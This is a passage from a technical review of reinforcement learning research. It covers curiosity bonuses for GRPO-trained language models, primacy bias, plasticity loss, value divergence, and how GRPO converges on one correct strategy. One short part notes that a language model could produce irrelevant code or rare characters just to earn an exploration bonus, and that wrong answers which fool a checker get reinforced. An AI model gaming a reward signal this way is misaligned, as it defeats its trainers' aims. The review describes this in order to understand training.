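
With ω = 1, B is 0.105 if the model gave every token of an answer a probability of 0.9. A correct answer then earns 1.105, and a wrong one −0.895. At a probability of 0.6, B is 0.51, so the cap applies and the rewards are 1.33 and −0.67. Surprising answers therefore get a larger reward when correct and a smaller penalty when wrong than confident ones do, but a wrong answer never earns a positive reward.

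With GRPO, however, a negative reward can still become a positive advantage. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, four of them confident and four surprising, with the rewards just calculated. GRPO subtracts the group's average, about −0.78, from each reward and divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives the surprising answers an advantage of 1 and the confident ones −1. The bonus therefore makes the model more likely to repeat four wrong answers because they were unusual, when it would otherwise have learned nothing from this group. This might help it find a new method, but the signal doesn't distinguish a promising attempt from nonsense.

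Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, avoid this by capping the advantage instead of the reward:

- A positive advantage A can rise to at most (1 + α)A.
- A negative advantage A can rise to at most (1 − α)A, where α is between 0 and 1.

If one answer in eight is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, and with α = 0.5 the bonus can raise it to at most −0.19. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the bonus leaves it at zero. The bonus therefore does nothing on problems the model never solves, where a new approach would be most valuable.

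Zhang and colleagues use a bonus that estimates how often the model has produced similar text. Each time a token's internal representation comes up in training, the method flips 20 virtual coins, scored 1 or −1, and a separate network learns to predict the results. If a representation has come up n times, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its n flips. The expected square of that average is 1/n, so the squared prediction estimates the inverse of the visit count. Zhang and colleagues average this estimate over selected tokens in an answer, take the square root and compare the result with those of the other answers to the same prompt. They select only runs of neighbouring tokens with high values, and they exclude things like irrelevant code and rare characters, which a model could produce just to earn the bonus.

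Dai and colleagues had tried a simpler count, which grouped whole answers by their internal representations. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

Both bonuses improved average scores modestly. Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 48.2% to 50.6% across four mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout training gave an average of 48.2%, the same as no bonus. The best schedule kept it strong early on and then cut it abruptly.

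Dai and colleagues also tried a disagreement bonus with PPO, which trains a value network alongside the language model. They gave that network several outputs, trained each on its own sample of the data, and used the spread between their estimates as the bonus, with a similar cap on the advantage. Sixteen outputs raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues' count bonus raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and average pass@k from 65.8% to 67.4%. In their other experiment, they trained a model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a benchmark it hadn't trained on. Before reinforcement learning, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 94.6% of the questions. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 82.9% while raising single-attempt accuracy from 69.0% to 74.7%. With the bonus, single-attempt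 accuracy was higher still, at 78.0%, but the 16-attempt figure was 85.6%, which made up less than a quarter of the drop.

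## What do the primacy bias experiments show?

A curiosity bonus can help an agent that lacks useful experience, but some agents have the experience they need and still can't learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can happen when a network trains too much on the first data it sees. The network overfits, meaning it matches the details of that small sample so closely that it does badly on anything else. They call this form of overfitting primacy bias.

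Their heavy-priming test takes this to an extreme. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common method for robot control, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC normally updates its networks once per step. Here, the agent collected 100 data points, and the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those alone before resuming normal training. After almost a million new data points, the agent still hadn't recovered. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

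The damage may not always be permanent. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) primed agents on 1,000 data points from random actions in a simpler task. They found that the agents could still learn, though very slowly, and attributed the slowness mainly to value estimates that grew out of control.

### Useful data, damaged network

Nobody would train an agent 100,000 times on 100 data points in practice, so Nikishin and colleagues also tested a milder case. They trained a SAC agent on the same running task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent also made nine updates per step, but its returns rose quickly towards the best possible level.

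The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data, and the problem was in its network. The new agent also kept collecting its own data, so it avoided the problem that Ostrovski and colleagues found in agents that learn only from another agent's play. The two agents differed in their training history, since the new one never had to learn from a nearly empty buffer. The test doesn't show which part of that history caused the failure.

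Something similar happened in a task where an agent has to swing a pole upright and is rewarded only when it succeeds. One agent made no progress, even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. The agent already had successes to learn from, so more exploration wouldn't have been the obvious remedy.

### More updates per step

The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes for each step it takes in its environment. A high ratio is useful when data are hard to collect, as with physical robots, because the agent can learn more from each step. But it also means more training before the agent has seen much. At a ratio of 32, an agent makes 32,000 updates while its buffer grows from 1,000 steps to 2,000. Most of those steps come from a poor early policy and may be very similar. If the network overfits to them, the agent behaves worse and collects worse data,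 which makes recovery harder.

Replay also favours early data in a simpler way. The agent can draw an old experience from the buffer for longer than a new one. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, worked out how large this effect is. With uniform replay, the expected number of times an agent draws its t-th experience over N steps is roughly

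B × ln(N/t)

where B is the replay ratio times the number of experiences in each training batch. With one update per step and batches of 256, an agent that takes a million steps draws its 1,000th experience about 1,770 times and its 900,000th about 27 times. A ratio of 10 multiplies both numbers by ten, so it doesn't make replay any more lopsided. The extra harm at high ratios therefore has to come from how much the network trains before new data arrive, or from what repeated updates do to it.

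Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC at five replay ratios on ten control tasks, where the highest possible score is about 1,000. Their scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results and ignore the best and worst quarters. They also tested a remedy called a reset, which gives the network new random weights at regular intervals:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
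|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, SAC did best with the fewest updates per step and had almost stopped learning at 256. With resets, it did best at 32. At one update per step, resets seemed to hurt performance, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Forgetting the behaviour but keeping the data

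A reset in these experiments re-initialises some or all of the network but keeps the replay buffer. The agent loses its learned behaviour but still has a record of its past actions and their results, so it usually recovers within a few thousand steps. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, the agent had to learn almost from scratch after each reset and performed much worse.

Resets improved all three methods that Nikishin and colleagues tested. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with very limited playing time, resets raised the SPR agent's score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. On the control tasks, SAC's score rose from 501 to 656, and the score of DrQ, which learns control from camera images, rose from 569 to 762. Each comparison uses the best settings the researchers found with and without resets, so the gains include the benefit of being able to train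 more on each step.

How much of the network to reset depended on the agent. SAC did well with its whole network re-initialised every 200,000 steps. SPR did best when only the last of its five layers was reset, and resetting all of them lowered the score noticeably. The first reset usually helped the most, but on some tasks the agent needed several.

When the researchers reset DrQ to its original starting weights, it performed almost as well as when they reset it to new random ones. The original weights therefore don't seem to have been unlucky, and whatever went wrong must have happened during training.

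More familiar remedies for overfitting lowered SAC's score. A penalty on large weights reduced it from 501 to 412, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced it to 219. These results are surprising if the problem is ordinary overfitting.

Some tasks showed no sign of primacy bias. In cheetah-run, where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, SAC consistently succeeded without resets even at 32 updates per step, and resets caused only short dips in performance. The Atari results were also uneven. With resets, SPR's score more than doubled in Demon Attack but fell in Amidar, Asterix, Battle Zone and Hero.

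Resets also can't supply missing experience, so a fresh network will still overvalue an option whose only stored result is a lucky win. After a reset, the agent may behave differently for a while and happen to try something new, but the experiments don't separate that effect from better learning.

### Was early luck involved?

Nikishin and colleagues' experiments show that too much training on early data can damage a network, but not that the network keeps favoring whatever strategy succeeded first. In the heavy-priming test, the agent trained on 100 data points that didn't have to contain a lucky success, and it performed badly from then on. It had no winning strategy to hold on to. The researchers' illustration of primacy bias is closer to lock-in than their results are. It describes a guitarist who keeps falling back on the first, clumsy way he learned to play a passage, even after a friend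 shows him a better one. They don't report whether runs with better early rewards were more likely to get stuck.

One result suggests that chance in the rewards could make primacy bias worse. An agent can calculate its training targets from several real rewards in a row before it falls back on its own estimate, and longer targets contain more luck because they include more real rewards. At nine updates per step, resets improved SAC by 37% with one-step targets, 59% with three-step targets and 52% with five-step targets. For SPR, resets made no difference with three-step targets but improved performance by up to 40% with twenty-step targets. But longer targets also depend more on actions that an older policy chose, so luck may not be the reason resets helped more.

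Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested more directly whether an agent's start decides how well it ends up scoring. They chose five control tasks on which scores varied a lot between seeds. In a walking task, some of the 40 runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those never did. A bad start could explain this, so they trained pairs of agents that shared their starting weights and first batch of experience, with everything else left to chance. If the start decided the outcome, paired agents should have scored similarly, but across ten pairs per task, the correlation between their scores was close to zero.

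The researchers traced the failed runs to networks whose outputs had grown so large that the agent's actions stayed at their extremes, where the learning signal almost vanishes. Fixing this and one other problem cut the standard deviation between runs by more than a factor of three, averaged over 21 tasks. These results are good evidence against the idea that the first experience determines the outcome. But ten pairs could miss a modest correlation, and the shared experience came only from random actions, so a lucky success soon after the agent began to learn could still have mattered.

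A decisive experiment would give two groups of agents the same amount of early data and the same number of updates, and vary only the early rewards. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the worse of two routes gives extra reward for the first few thousand steps. Researchers would then remove the extra reward and count how many agents in each group still took the worse route. No published study seems to have done this with a game-playing or control agent.

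In the closest experiment, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic word problems for 500 steps, with eight answers per problem. For the first 50 steps, they rewarded correct answers in five runs and wrong answers in another five. For the other 450 steps, a coin toss decided every reward in both groups. Accuracy started at about 14%. By the end, it had risen by 28.0 percentage points on average in the group that began with correct answers rewarded and fallen by 7.7 points in the other. With coin-toss rewards throughout, it fell by 4.0 points.

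Early rewards seem to have had a lasting effect in some of these runs. Three of the five runs that began with correct rewards finished between 54% and 90.5%. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1% and 3%. With so few runs, the difference in how many made large gains could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would keep a bad strategy despite evidence against it, because the later rewards gave no evidence either way. Nor were the early rewards flukes, since they followed a consistent rule.

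Language-model researchers have also started to use "primacy bias" more broadly. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to habits a model learned in pretraining, before it received any reward.

### Do newer agents still need resets?

Resets have become a common way to train at high replay ratios, but they cause regular drops in performance and waste computation because the agent has to relearn so much (*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, 2025). According to *AltNet* (2025), keeping several networks and resetting one at a time reduces the drops but doesn't remove them, since a newly reset network can still choose actions. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) proposes forgetting selectively instead of resetting networks.

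The results still vary by task. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that agents needed more frequent resets at higher replay ratios, but that resets could also destroy useful structure in the network. Even without a reset, the agents sometimes regained part of their ability to learn as new data came in.

Kang and colleagues argue that resets aren't enough, because the agent still replays old data more than new data. They trained SAC at a replay ratio of 10 with seven resets and found that its errors on recent data still grew during training. They then made older experiences less likely to be replayed. An experience's weight falls by 0.01% per step, reaching 0.37 after 10,000 steps and a minimum of 0.1 after about 23,000. They also added new layers to the critic after resets. Together, the two changes raised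 final scores by 53% on a humanoid walking task and 27% on a cheetah running task, compared with SAC with resets.

The argument from replay counts is weaker than these results. The counts cover the whole run, including training that a reset later erased. After a reset at step 800,000, the new network is as likely to draw the first experience as the 799,999th, so the oldest data have no advantage over other data from before the reset. The improved agent also still used resets, and the main reported gains don't separate the effect of fading old data from that of a growing network.

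Kang and colleagues also found that their fading rule did better than prioritized replay. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets helped SPR, which already used prioritized replay. Replaying surprising experiences more often therefore doesn't reliably prevent primacy bias, but neither result shows that it makes the bias worse.

Some recent agents avoid the problem by making far fewer updates. *FlashSAC* (2026) runs 1,024 simulated robots in parallel and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new steps, with large batches and a larger network than usual. This works when simulation takes little compute, but a single physical robot can't collect data that fast.

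Some agents can make many updates per step without resets. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which changes SAC's network so that its weights and internal signals keep a fixed overall size. Across 57 control tasks, SimbaV2's average normalised score without resets was 0.848 with one update per step, 0.892 with two and 0.911 with eight. The gain from two to eight updates is within the margin of error, but there was no sign of the decline that Nikishin and colleagues saw in ordinary SAC. Adding resets made SimbaV2 slightly worse. On the hardest tasks, an earlier version, Simba, stopped improving beyond one or two updates per step unless the researchers reset it.

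SimbaV2 also changed how the agent estimates values and scales rewards. When Lee and colleagues kept those changes but removed the fixed-size constraint, the agent no longer benefited from higher replay ratios. SimbaV2 still learns from a replay buffer in which the earliest experiences stay available the longest, so whether heavy reuse of early data damages an agent also depends on how its network responds to repeated updates.

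## Is the cause overfitting, lost plasticity or runaway value estimates?

Nikishin and colleagues blamed the damage to their agents' networks on overfitting to early experience. Later researchers traced similar failures to value estimates that grow without limit, to parts of the network that stop responding, or to early features that the network hardly revises. These explanations call for different remedies, and not all give early experience a special role.

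### Value estimates that drive themselves up

If a critic had only overfitted, its values would be right for the experiences it trained on and wrong for others. Hussing and colleagues checked this in their version of the heavy-priming test, with up to 100,000 updates. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no state could be worth much more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The estimates started at a reasonable level but then exploded, even for the experiences the critic had trained on, a failure called value divergence. The longer the priming lasted, the larger the estimates grew and the worse the agents did afterwards.

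Runaway value estimates can start because the agent estimates the next state's value by assuming it will take the action its current policy would choose there. If the agent has never tried that action in that state, its buffer contains no data to correct a bad estimate.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and values the current state at w and the next state at 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of w is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.99, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises w to 1.098. That also raises the estimated value of the next state, so the next error is larger. After 100 such updates, w is above 11,000. The agent has learned nothing about the world, because all of its surprise came from its own estimates. Training on what happens after the next state would bring w back down, but only once the agent has that experience.

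Hussing and colleagues tested this account by adding a penalty that kept the policy close to actions in the buffer. The values still diverged, but much less. They also suspect that Adam, a common optimiser that carries momentum from one update to the next, makes the values grow faster.

Their remedy changes one line of code. A critic's earlier layers compute features, and its last layer adds these up with different weights. The remedy divides the features by their overall length, so that (30, 40) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and only the last layer can produce large values. After 100,000 priming updates, agents with this change started learning immediately.

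The change also helped in normal training. On a set of 15 control tasks, normalised agents that made 8 updates per step did about as well on average as ordinary agents that made 32 and used resets. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random, while the normalised agent did very well with only one update per step.

In ordinary training, values diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start, which is hard to explain by overfitting to early data. But normalised agents did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting the actor recovered a good part of the difference. Since the actor doesn't estimate values, something besides the value estimates must also have gone wrong.

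### Networks that gradually stop learning

Value divergence can't explain failures in networks that don't estimate values. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses, and the tasks didn't get harder on average. In early tasks, the best networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

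This declining ability to fit new targets is called plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues also found it in a simulated ant learning to walk with PPO. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although the task had never changed. PPO discards old experience, so the ant can't have been overfitting to a buffer of early data. But PPO does use a value network, so the image experiment is better evidence that value divergence isn't the only cause.

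Sudden task changes may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks stayed plastic for longer when tasks changed gradually.

Dohare and colleagues saw three changes inside the failing networks:

- **Growing weights.** Each update then changes the network by a smaller proportion.
- **Falling feature rank.** Rank measures how many independent directions the features vary in. Two units that always give the same output add only one direction between them.
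- **Dormant units.** These hardly respond to any input.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores a unit by dividing the average size of its output by the average for its layer. If the layer averages 1 and a unit averages 0.05, the unit scores 0.05, which makes it dormant at the paper's usual threshold of 0.1. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so training can't revive it directly. In Atari agents, dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training didn't affect performance.

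To find out what makes units dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they periodically shuffled the labels, the number rose, jumping at each shuffle. Dormant units also accumulated in Atari agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, so changes in the data weren't necessary for units to become dormant. But when they replaced the agents' learning targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell.

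In TD learning, these targets move because the agent computes them from its own estimates. Suppose a stored step has no reward and leads to a state that the agent values at 0.5. With γ = 1, the step's target is 0.5. If the agent later values that state at 0.8, the target rises to 0.8, and a step the agent had already learned produces a prediction error again. Some of this movement is necessary, because it is how the values of earlier states come to reflect a distant reward. But the network has to keep fitting new targets even when the world and the data stay the same.

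If inactive units are the problem, reviving them should help. Sokar and colleagues gave dormant units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the network's output almost unchanged. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, this worked better than resets or a penalty on large weights. Re-initialising randomly chosen units instead caused performance to collapse.

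Dohare and colleagues' version, continual backpropagation, re-initialises the least useful units a few at a time. In one network, it replaced about one unit per 512-unit layer every 200 updates. It prevented plasticity loss in the image tasks and, when combined with a small penalty on large weights, kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. A penalty alone also helped, but the weights became so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour.

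### Networks that keep their early features

A network can also fit new data well but generalize poorly from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to lazy learning, in which a network changes its outputs but hardly changes its features, so it has to solve a new problem with features it learned on the old one. In feature learning, the network also revises its features.

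Small networks were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, using only a fifth of the possible sums. Nearly all the networks memorised these sums within about a thousand steps, but many still failed on the other sums. They solved new sums only after their features had changed substantially, a delayed improvement called grokking. Even after several hundred thousand steps of lazy training, in which features barely change, raising the learning rate to 0.01 could trigger grokking, while 0.001 was too low.

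Lyle and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. For Adam, it is roughly

η / ‖θ‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate falls to a tenth, although the setting the programmer chose hasn't changed.

In their main test, they trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the full set. Ordinarily, a network that starts on a small sample ends up less accurate on new photographs than one that has the full set from the start. The researchers raised the learning rate again when the extra data arrived and kept the weights from growing. The features then changed much more, and the networks reached the same accuracy whichever sample they had started with. When they let the weights grow, updates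 of similar size changed the features less.

The labels were fixed and correct, so neither moving targets nor diverging values can explain the lost accuracy. Inactive units don't explain it well either, because networks with relatively more of them didn't necessarily have a larger gap. This result is the closest to Nikishin and colleagues' original idea, since the early sample did hold the network back. It also gives a reason why a network would keep relying on that sample.

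The remedy was harder to apply to Atari agents. With few updates per step, raising the learning rate repeatedly gave about the same final scores as letting it decline once. With many updates, it helped in several games but made learning unstable in others. Ten cycles early in training followed by a constant low rate worked much better. Revising features also has a drawback. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks that do more of it forget more of what they learned before.

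### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with ten seeds each. They measured overfitting by dividing the critic's TD error on fresh data by its error on training data. Resets were the most reliable remedy at 16 updates per step. But resets also changed the measures of overfitting and overestimation, often more than remedies designed for those problems did. An improvement after a reset is therefore compatible with every explanation in this section.

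Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, reduced overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it. It was essential on the dog tasks but did very poorly on tasks with a robot arm. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse.

The effective learning rate may help explain this conflict. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that normalisation makes the output of parts of a network independent of the size of their weights. The weights can then grow, which lowers the effective learning rate until learning stalls. Normalisation may therefore stop values from exploding but make the network slower to change. SimbaV2 fixes the size of both its weights and its signals, so its success without resets doesn't show which of these problems mattered more.

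*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the symptoms more directly, using 612 training runs with very wide networks. An automatic guard stopped any run whose critic error or value estimates exploded. On a cheetah-running task with 16 updates per step, more than three-quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the agents kept improving and the guard stopped none of them. Resetting the critic still led to better scores in all six paired runs, so the unreset networks were somewhat impaired.

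On two other tasks, with four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs and 11 of 32. The researchers checked which measurements at step 15,000 predicted a stop by step 80,000. In the table, 1 means that a measurement ranked every stopped run above every other run, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Two-legged walker | Four-legged ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
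| Fall in feature rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Growing value estimates were a good warning sign that a run would be stopped, but dormant units were useless as a warning. The guard stopped runs when it detected exploding errors or values, so this test favours value growth and can't identify the cause of slow or mediocre learning. Falling rank predicted the stops about as well as value growth did, and the two tended to begin at about the same time. Layer normalisation reduced the number of stopped runs on the walking task from 17 of 32 to none, but it also lowered the typical final score, so preventing divergence was not enough to make the agents learn well.

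Common measurements can miss lost plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network with a high feature rank can be completely unable to learn a particular task. In their example with 100 inputs, the features have a rank of 98 out of a possible 100, but they are identical for the two inputs that the new task requires the network to tell apart, so gradient descent makes no progress. Counting dormant units can also miss damage. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) describes units in multi-agent systems that hold back learning without being dormant, and reviving dormant units doesn't fix them.

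In December 2025, *AltNet* still described the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. The later results make a single cause look unlikely. Value divergence seems to cause many of the sudden failures in agents that make many updates per step, while the slower declines probably have several causes.

### Can these problems cause lock-in?

A network can lose plasticity without any early luck. Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers became worse at learning even though they received no rewards and so had no lucky strategy to keep. An agent can also get locked into an early strategy without a network fault, as the greedy slot-machine agent does, since it has no network.

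Hussing and colleagues may have found a case of the second kind in a task where a one-legged robot has to hop. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. The normalised agent's values no longer diverged, but it got stuck on a poor strategy until the researchers switched to a single critic, which let it escape and do better than an agent with full resets. They suspect that the lower estimates had made the agent too pessimistic, which would fit the hot stove effect. They didn't report whether early luck determined which strategy the agent got stuck on. Using a single critic also made learning unstable on some other tasks.

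Chance clearly affects which networks break down. The runs that Bu and colleagues compared on each task differed only in their seeds, and the first 15,000 steps already gave a good indication of which ones would fail. But the failing runs had runaway value estimates, which is different from settling on a strategy that had worked early.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing the role of luck. Random noise should average out over a long run unless the network gives early samples too much weight. If it does, resets should help more as the noise increases. This happened when they added noise to SAC agents' observations in three control tasks. When they added noise to the agents' actions instead, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow with the noise.

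They also measured plasticity directly by periodically training a copy of the critic to fit randomly shifted versions of its own predictions and recording the fraction of the error it removed. For example, if the error fell from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity was 0.8. On a four-legged running task, most runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity, and ordinary SAC's value estimates also diverged under heavy noise. On a humanoid walking task, many agents failed with only mild plasticity loss and no comparable overestimation. On an easier task, noise preserved plasticity. These results can't show that agents committed to flukes, because each setting had only five seeds and there was no record of which early samples were misleading.

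Exploration and plasticity may also affect each other. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that how widely a PPO agent varies its actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

Lazy learning is the most plausible of these explanations for how early luck could lock an agent into a strategy. If an agent's first successes determine which features its network learns, later evidence may only change how the network combines them, and a better strategy that depends on different features would be hard to learn. Lyle and colleagues' image experiment shows that early data can limit what a network learns later in this way. But their early data were a random sample of correctly labelled photographs, so it doesn't show what happens when the early data are misleading.

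## Do language models settle on whichever correct strategy they happened to sample?

A language model trained with GRPO can lose correct strategies, because it learns only from the few answers it sampled and gets the same reward for every correct one. Runaway value estimates, which ruin some game-playing and control agents, can't be the cause, because GRPO doesn't train a critic. Overfitting to an old replay buffer is also ruled out, because standard GRPO discards its answers after use.

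### How GRPO turns surprise into an update

GRPO gives each answer the advantage

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and a share p of the group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). With eight answers, this gives:

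| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |

A lone success gets 2.65 times the advantage of each success in an evenly split group. Part of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that step, which would make the advantages 0.875 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.75. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that on Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, the division raises the share of the total update due to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

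The last column uses a formula derived in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gives the total as 2K√(p(1 − p)) for a group of K answers. So a correct answer gets the strongest push when it is the only one in its group, but the model changes more overall when the group is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers. On Big-Math, 44% of problems produce no update with groups of eight because every answer earns the same reward, and 17% still produce none with groups of 64.

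A wrong method that passes the checker also gets the strongest push if the other seven answers fail. This could happen often on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and the checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Wrong answers then make up about 71% of those that pass.

### Why equally correct strategies don't stay equal

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that the reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers. A model that always uses one correct method earns a reward of 1 on every attempt, and so does a model that divides its attempts evenly among three correct methods. The objective favours neither, so which one results depends on the training process.

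Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra on 40% of attempts, solves it by geometry on another 40%, and gets it wrong on the remaining 20%. A group of eight attempts contains equal numbers of algebra and geometry answers only about 16% of the time. If a group contains four algebra answers, two geometry answers and two wrong ones, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58. In a simple softmax policy with one preference per method, the preference for algebra rises by 4 × 0.58 = 2.3 and the preference for geometry by 1.2, before multiplying by the learning rate. The model is then more likely to use algebra than geometry in the next group, even though both methods gave correct answers.

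The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct strategies is

η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer, and π₁ and π₂ are the strategies' probabilities. At equal probabilities this is zero, so chance has to create the first gap. After that, the gap tends to widen.

A strategy with a probability well below 1/K seldom appears in a group of K samples. With K = 8, a strategy with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. Meanwhile, the other correct strategies keep gaining probability. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of the rare strategy irreversible, which is a little too strong, since the model could still sample it by chance.

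Surprise then does little to help a rare method, because GRPO measures surprise against the whole group. A correct answer that uses a rare method gets an advantage of 2.65 only if the other seven answers are wrong. If six of them are correct, it gets 0.38, the same as each of those six. If all seven are correct, its advantage is zero.

Lochab and colleagues tested this account on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran each starting condition with five seeds for 300 updates. When the three correct outputs began with equal probability, one of them came to dominate in every run, but which one was arbitrary. The first output dominated in three runs, and each of the others in one. When the first output began with 41% of the probability on correct outputs, against 32% and 27% for the other two, it dominated in all five runs.

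Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't always protect rare strategies better. *F-GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different numbers of samples per prompt and measured how much less likely the model became to produce correct answers that had been rare before training. The drop was largest with eight samples, smaller with 32 and smallest with two.

A model can lose a rare correct method when the groups of answers it trains on leave that method out. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and 2% of all its answers use the rare method. The method becomes less likely when a group misses it but still produces an update, which requires both a correct and a wrong answer. The chance of that is 48% with two answers, 84% with eight and 52% with 32. It is highest at the middle size because small groups often produce no update and large ones are more likely to include the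 rare method.

Losing an equally good strategy isn't lock-in as defined here, but it can hurt a model if the task changes. Suppose one of three methods stops working, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. A model that used all three equally still succeeds on two-thirds of its attempts, while a model that used only one either loses nothing or fails completely. With a single attempt, both do equally well on average. With ten attempts, the model that kept all three will almost certainly succeed at least once, while the other still has a one-in-three chance of failing every time.

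### Does the most common strategy win, or a random one?

Two other analyses from 2026 give different answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) concludes that GRPO on average leaves the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, but that sampling noise makes them wander until one or a few answers take over. The paper calls this neutral drift, a term from genetics for changes in a gene's frequency that natural selection doesn't cause. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the correct strategy with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, even without sampling noise.

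The disagreement comes mainly from the update each analysis assumes. As in Lattimore's bandits, the ordinary softmax gradient changes a strategy's preference on average in proportion to

π × (A − Ā)

where π is the strategy's probability, A is its average advantage and Ā is the policy's average advantage. The natural gradient divides this by π, which leaves only A − Ā.

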